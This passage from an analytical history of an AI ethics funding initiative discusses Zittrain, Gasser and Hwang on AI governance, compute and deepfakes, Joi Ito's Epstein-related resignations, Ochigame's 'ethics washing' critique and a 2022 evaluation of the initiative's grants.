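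Zittrain came close to this idea in 2019, when he predicted that people would build things that only other AI could predict and nobody would understand. How much AI contributes to AI research has now been measured to some extent. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of benchmark progress in one, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, in case it helped competitors. This is very close to what Zittrain feared in his essay, that the debt would build up inside companies, where academics could not see it.

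### Gasser's layers

Gasser has been more interested in which institutions should make the rules than in finding one rule. In 2017 he and Virgilio Almeida, a Brazilian computer scientist, published *A Layered Model for AI Governance*. They borrowed the idea of layers from the internet, whose engineers divide its work this way so that they can change one layer without rebuilding the rest. Their technical layer covers data management, standards and ways to hold algorithms accountable. Above it is an ethical layer of principles, and above that a social and legal layer of norms, regulation and legislation. They suggested starting with standards and principles, and writing specific laws once the uses of AI had matured.

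A pretrial risk assessment shows how the layered model works. In the technical layer, engineers document the records behind the score and compare its predictions with what defendants did. In the ethical layer, somebody chooses the principles the score has to satisfy, such as fairness between racial groups. In the social and legal layer, legislators decide whether courts may use the score, who audits it, and how a defendant can challenge it. The layers make a good checklist. For example, a supplier that publishes only accuracy figures has covered just part of the technical layer.

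The layers in Gasser and Almeida's model are harder to separate than those of a network. An engineer cannot finish the technical work without knowing whether the score should meet the critics' standard of racial fairness or the defenders'. The model helps to identify this as an ethical choice, but it doesn't show who should make the choice or what happens when the layers conflict. The order in which to address the layers is also debatable. The Massachusetts letters, which Gasser signed, asked legislators to study the tools before requiring one, and the legislators first had to decide whether they wanted a score at all.

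Gasser returned to these questions in *Guardrails* (2024), written with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford. They distrust rushing to technical solutions and prefer social rules that leave individuals room to choose and that people can revise as they learn. Their view of rules in general is attractive, but it gives a regulator facing a particular AI system less guidance than his layered model did. Gasser has continued this work at the Technical University of Munich.

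### Hwang on chips

Hwang focused on hardware instead. While directing the Initiative, he wrote *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper on compute, the chips and processing power needed to train and run AI systems. He complained that most accounts of AI's effects mentioned chips only to say that they had become faster.

Hwang argues that a government can control chips more easily than software or research. Researchers publish their methods openly, anyone can download the software, and more people learn to use it every year, but few companies make the chips. In late 2017 Nvidia had 72.8% of the market for graphics processors, the chips most used in machine learning. Nvidia designs its chips but pays others to manufacture them, chiefly the Taiwanese company TSMC, which had 59% of the contract manufacturing market in 2016. Few companies could compete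 with TSMC, since one advanced factory can cost $20 billion. Anyone who wants to find out who is building large AI systems, or to stop them, therefore has only a few companies to deal with.

The same facts led Hwang to expect a conflict between the United States and China. American companies led in chip design, but about three quarters of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China. China was planning to spend $100 billion to $150 billion on its own chip industry. The Obama administration had restricted sales of advanced processors to Chinese supercomputing sites in 2015. Hwang expected export controls to play a significant part in governing AI.

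He also expected the training of the most advanced systems to stay in a few large centres, while the finished systems could spread to phones, cars and cameras, sometimes on specialised chips that are hard to change afterwards. He thought regulators might therefore put more responsibility on developers to check their systems before release. He expected computing power to help the largest companies. A company with enough of it can, for instance, train a farm robot in simulation without the years of machinery data that an established manufacturer has.

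As he expected, the American government acted in October 2022 to restrict exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It tightened the rules a year later and eased some of them in 2025. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) developed the argument further in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute suits regulation because it can be detected and measured, governments can deny people access to it, and few companies produce it.

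Hwang had warned that the advantage might not last, because researchers could learn to do more with less computing power, and worries about access to chips might encourage them to. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives this some support. It trained the model behind its success of January 2025 on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the controls. But its founder had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, so the controls were evidently having an effect. DeepSeek then published the model for anyone to download, which controls on training cannot reverse.

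### Hwang on deepfakes

Hwang was more relaxed about deepfakes, the realistic fake video and audio that machine learning can produce. In *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment* (2020), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he reasoned that propagandists use the easiest method that works. Mislabelling an old video takes almost no effort, while a convincing fake of a particular person took data, computing power and skill. He therefore expected the most serious threat to come from sophisticated groups making fakes for a specific purpose. Among other measures, he proposed marking public training data so that detectors could recognise fakes made with it.

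His point about incentives still seems sound, but the costs have fallen sharply. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Hwang has since followed the technology as host of *Mixture of Experts*, a podcast on AI news that IBM launched in 2024.

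### Where the three agree and differ

None of the three relies on individual users to keep AI in check. Zittrain thinks that asking people to opt out of data collection wears them out, Gasser looks to institutions, and Hwang looks to the few companies that make chips. All three think some of the work has to begin early. Gasser and Almeida would start with standards and leave specific laws for later, while Zittrain wants duties and labels for agents before they become widespread. Gasser's model gives ethical principles their own layer, but Hwang doubts that such principles will hold for long as more people learn to use the technology.

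Zittrain, Gasser and Hwang differ most over where to intervene, and the right place seems to depend on the danger. Cloning a voice takes so little computing that chip controls cannot prevent it. A duty of loyalty to users doesn't help the person who gets the call, though a label on the call might. Labels and duties to users have little effect on self-improving AI that a company is still developing privately, but as long as developing it takes a great many chips, a government can find out who has them.

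## Resignations, departures and the charge of serving the industry

Joi Ito began raising money from Jeffrey Epstein in 2013, when MIT had not prepared for dealing with controversial donors. Epstein, a financier, had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a person under 18 for prostitution. His gifts to the Media Lab eventually ended Ito's career at MIT.

### How Ito lost his posts

Federal authorities arrested Epstein on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019, and he died in jail in August. On 15 August Ito apologised publicly for taking Epstein's money. He had accepted $525,000 for the Media Lab and, as Physics World reported, another $1.2 million for investment funds he controlled.

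Two researchers, Ethan Zuckerman and J. Nathan Matias, left the lab in protest, according to The Scientist. Zuckerman, who directed the lab's Center for Civic Media, explained on 20 August that his group worked on social justice and the inclusion of marginalised people. Matias's CivilServant project, which runs experiments with online communities, had received money from the Initiative. But hundreds of faculty, students and alumni signed a petition supporting Ito.

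On 6 September *The New Yorker* reported that the lab had a closer fundraising relationship with Epstein than it had admitted, and had tried to conceal this. Ito resigned the next day as the lab's director and as an MIT professor. He also gave up a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and, as the Associated Press (2019) reported, his seats on the boards of the New York Times Company, the MacArthur Foundation and Knight Foundation. He had now left one of the Initiative's host centres and the board of one of its donors.

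It is less clear whether the Media Lab lost any of the Initiative's money because of the scandal that led Ito to resign. The lab's grants covered 2017 and 2018, while Berkman Klein also received one for 2019. The scandal only broke in the summer of 2019, so the decision not to fund the lab for a third year may well have been made before then.

### What MIT's inquiry found

MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) drew on interviews with 59 people and more than 610,000 emails and other documents.

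Ito met Epstein at a conference in February 2013 and cultivated him as a donor. Three MIT vice-presidents knew about Epstein's conviction and debated whether to take his money. As a compromise, they agreed that MIT would accept gifts for the lab as long as they stayed small and anonymous, so that Epstein could not use them to repair his reputation. He made six gifts, totalling $525,000, between 2013 and 2017. Ito could spend $100,000 as he chose, $300,000 supported a research fellow whom Epstein had introduced to Ito, and $125,000 supported a professor at the lab. These sums account for the full amount, so none of it was a gift to the Initiative.

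Braceras and her co-authors concluded that accepting the gifts could not have violated policy, because MIT had no policy on controversial donors. That reason makes the finding weaker than it sounds, and they still blamed "collective and significant errors in judgment".

In a March 2026 statement, Ito wrote that the inquiry had confirmed that he had consulted senior administrators, that they had approved the donations, and that he had broken no law or policy. The first two claims are right, and they mean that Ito did not hide the gifts from MIT's leadership. The third is less certain, because the statement about the law that MIT quoted in MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein* clears members of the senior administration, and Ito was not one of them.

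Epstein visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone in the central administration knew about the visits. Staff in the lab and the administration had warned against taking his money, but their superiors ignored them until late 2017. The executive committee of MIT's governing body regretted that the warnings had been ignored and singled out Ito's "central role" in bringing Epstein into the university.

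The committee also criticised the anonymity because only a select few could see in the donor database how much Epstein had given. This made it hard for Ito's own colleagues to audit the lab's donors, although he had wanted the public to be able to audit AI systems that affect everyone.

Some of the press coverage was harsher than the evidence allowed. The investigators found that MIT had never labeled Epstein "disqualified" from giving in its database, contrary to press reports, and that the label only marks a donor as inactive or uninterested. They also found no evidence for reports that he had secured at least $7.5 million for the lab from Bill Gates and the investor Leon Black, though he had claimed to have arranged their gifts.

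### Ito in Japan, and the other departures

Ito returned to Japan, where he advised the government's Digital Agency from 2021 and became president of the Chiba Institute of Technology, a private university near Tokyo, in 2023. His ties to Epstein drew attention again when the US Department of Justice released large parts of its Epstein files between December 2025 and January 2026. Jeffrey Hall, a lecturer at Kanda University, reported in the magazine of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, FCCJ (2026), that Ito had written more than 8,000 emails to Epstein and that they showed a friendship that went beyond raising money for the lab. Hall also reported that the documents contained no proof of criminal wrongdoing by Ito, who says that he never saw or learned of any evidence of Epstein's abuse.

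Ito then left several posts. According to Reuters' *Joichi Ito, linked with Epstein, to leave Japan government panel* (2026), the newspaper Sankei reported that the government would not reappoint him to the committee of a $407 million programme for a start-up campus in Tokyo. Ito said he did not intend to seek another term. He also announced he would stop advising on the Digital Agency's digital society project. Digital Garage, a financial technology company he co-founded, said he would retire as an executive in March and leave its board in June.

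He kept the university presidency. In *Regarding Media Coverage Concerning Our University's President* (2026), the Chiba Institute of Technology said its trust in him was unchanged, partly because the MIT inquiry had examined all the emails between the two men. But Braceras and colleagues wrote that their collection had limits, particularly for emails outside MIT's system, text messages and deleted emails, and they looked at off-campus contacts only where these related to donations or visits. The inquiry is therefore good evidence about how MIT handled the gifts, but not about the whole relationship.

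Hwang and Gasser left more quietly. Hwang had stepped down as director by October 2021, while the Initiative was still running. Gasser stopped running Berkman Klein to become a professor at the Technical University of Munich. Zittrain stayed and still teaches at Harvard.

### Ochigame's charge

Three months after Ito resigned, a former member of his research group argued that the trouble went well beyond Epstein. Rodrigo Ochigame had worked on AI ethics at the Media Lab for 14 months as a graduate student, and stopped on the day of Ito's first apology. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame accused the field that Ito had helped to build of serving the technology industry. The argument has roughly these steps:

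1. A government can treat a controversial technology in three ways. It can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, it can require moderate technical adjustments, or it can restrict or ban the technology.
2. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. Large firms may even prefer moderate rules to none, because they can afford the staff to comply with them.
3. Talk of "ethical AI" concentrates on principles, responsible practices and the removal of bias, which all belong to the first two.
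4. Technology companies and investors paid for much of the academic work on the subject, and people from the industry ran many of the institutes.
5. Academics therefore lent their credibility to a campaign against legal restrictions, whatever each of them intended.

Face recognition is the clearest example. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned their own authorities from using it. Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Such a law makes sense if the main problem with face recognition is that it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. It would not satisfy people who object to the police tracking faces at all, because a more accurate system would make that tracking more effective.

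The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had made a similar complaint eight months before Ochigame. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported that he had accused companies of building an "industry" of "ethics washing". He feared that they were paying for academic debate to create an illusion of action and so delay real regulation. Ochigame added an account from inside one of the field's main centres.

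### The quarrel over California's bail bill

That account's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, to which the Media Lab belonged. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for California's Judicial Council about Senate Bill 10. The bill replaced cash bail with a system that relied more on pretrial risk assessment, and it required the council to address implicit bias in the assessment tools.

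Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft in December. It set out minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly, such as valid data, training for users, transparency and checks after the tools were introduced. They thought this treated an unjust practice as a technical fault that better data could repair. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether. One of them warned Ito that neither MIT nor the ACLU had any power in the Partnership, and that their membership mainly made it look legitimate.

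In response, the Partnership's staff added to the final version that many experts thought a court could never justly detain someone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek concession. The group urged Ito to leave the Partnership and spend the money on organisations doing more substantial work, but the Media Lab remained a member. California's voters rejected the new bail law in a 2020 referendum, so it never took effect.

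Ito privately agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote to David Siegel, a hedge fund co-chair, about the Partnership's treatment of risk scores: "They water down stuff we try to say." Siegel had proposed that social media companies regulate themselves through a body like the one that oversees American securities firms. Ito replied that he had concerns about self-regulation and mentioned the use of Facebook's services in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. He was also hoping that Siegel would give money. In January 2019, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of both DeepMind and the Partnership, discussed in front of Ochigame how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing". Both said they had started with better intentions.

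Neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to The Intercept's requests for comment. The emails make it hard to portray Ito as a willing lobbyist, since he was telling a billionaire he hoped would fund his work that the industry's own body was too weak. But they show that he knew about the problem and kept the lab in the Partnership anyway. Perhaps he thought he could do more from inside, though he doesn't say so in the messages Ochigame quotes.

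### What Ochigame inferred

Ochigame saw the emails, the draft and the meeting, and inferred from them that the field as a whole served a corporate strategy. The bail dispute supports that inference less well than it first appears to. Ochigame explains the Partnership's concession by pointing out that none of its major companies sold pretrial risk tools. But if so, the companies had little money at stake in the statement. They may have feared the precedent, because a state that bans one technology as beyond technical repair might also ban face recognition, which several of them sold. Or the statement may have been mild because a large and varied membership had to agree on it.

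The point about Hwang is weaker still. Ochigame notes, without naming him, that the fund's first director had come from Google. This is a fair reason to look closely at Hwang's decisions, but Ochigame gives no example of a grant that Hwang steered in Google's favour. Hwang's largest grant went to The Markup, which investigates technology companies, among others.

The donors are a better target for criticism. Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and Omidyar's organisations supplied about three quarters of the Initiative's money. Ochigame believed that Ito could take a bolder position because Knight Foundation largely supported the fund, but Knight had given less than a fifth of the money. Anyone running the Initiative therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with people who had made fortunes in the industry, though this doesn't show how much it affected their choices. Omidyar also funded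 The Intercept, which published the attack and disclosed the connection.

### Did the grants favour the industry?

The Initiative funded a campaign to ban face surveillance, a technology that Microsoft and Amazon were selling, although Ochigame's argument implies that its money should have gone mostly to voluntary principles and technical adjustments. The ACLU of Massachusetts ran the campaign, and the evaluators credit the organization with helping to bring about bans in the state. These bans belong to the third kind of regulation, and Ochigame's own list of strict regulations includes Somerville's.

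The Initiative also supported the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. The foundation's work contributed to New York City's POST Act, which requires the police to disclose their surveillance technology. The foundation also won two court rulings against using AI to implicate or imprison people. The POST Act is closer to the second kind of regulation, since the police can keep the tools they disclose, whereas the rulings restrict what the authorities may do.

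The leaders' own record is similarly mixed. In their letters to the Massachusetts legislature, they opposed a requirement to use risk scores but also asked for regular checks and better tools, which Ochigame would class as adjustments.

These cases show that the Initiative did not keep away from legal restrictions, but they do not refute Ochigame's broader charge, which is about the majority of well-funded work. The ACLU grant was about 2% of what the Initiative awarded. Ochigame also concedes that some of the research was useful and nuanced. A proper test would sort the Initiative's publications by the kind of regulation they support and compare them with work that had no industry money. Ochigame offers no such count. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues took the charge seriously enough to reprint the essay alongside other critical work on AI ethics in *Economies of Virtue*, but the reprint adds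 no new evidence for it.

The three kinds also overlap, because a technical requirement can work as a ban if no product can meet it. For example, a rule that courts may use only risk scores with proven causal benefits would remove most risk scores from use. Some technologies are also worth adjusting. Bias in software that reads medical scans is a reason to improve the software, and a researcher who works on that problem is not necessarily helping anyone avoid the law.

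### The 2022 evaluation

The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital in August 2021 to find out what the Initiative's money had achieved. Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents, surveyed grantees and conducted 30 interviews. They first had to reconstruct the Initiative's theory of change (how its grants were supposed to lead to results) because the leaders had only implied it.

They counted more than 250 publications and over a dozen products. Of the 39 grantees, about one in three (roughly 13) gave examples of having informed governments or companies, and about one in four (roughly 10) linked their work to an explicit change in policy or practice. Another seven, which had received a total of $1.4 million, reported only the work they had produced.

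The changes at companies look much like what Ochigame would have predicted. Grantees reported better information on Twitter, Pinterest, Google and Facebook, safety protections for users of the comment service Disqus, and assessments of bias in AI systems at Amazon and the bank HSBC. A company can make all of these changes without giving up a product. The restrictions came from local governments in the United States, largely through advocacy groups. This fits a modest version of the charge, that researchers who work with companies get the changes that companies are willing to make.

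Most of this evidence comes from the grantees, who had an interest in reporting success. A group that campaigned for a ban can truthfully link the ban to its work even if the ban would have passed anyway, and the evaluators had no comparison that could show whether it would have. The evaluators may also have missed changes at companies, which were harder to reach than public bodies and less likely to acknowledge a grantee's influence.

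Some of the organisations attracted money from other funders, a measure of success that depends less on their own opinion. The Markup had raised $25 million by the end of its grant. DigiChina, which began as a start-up project at the think tank New America, moved to Stanford with several years of funding.

The evaluators found less agreement about whether the Initiative had built a community. One view was that a community of people working on AI ethics "definitely exists" and that the two centres had contributed to it. Another was that the field was healthy but computer science and social science had never really come together.
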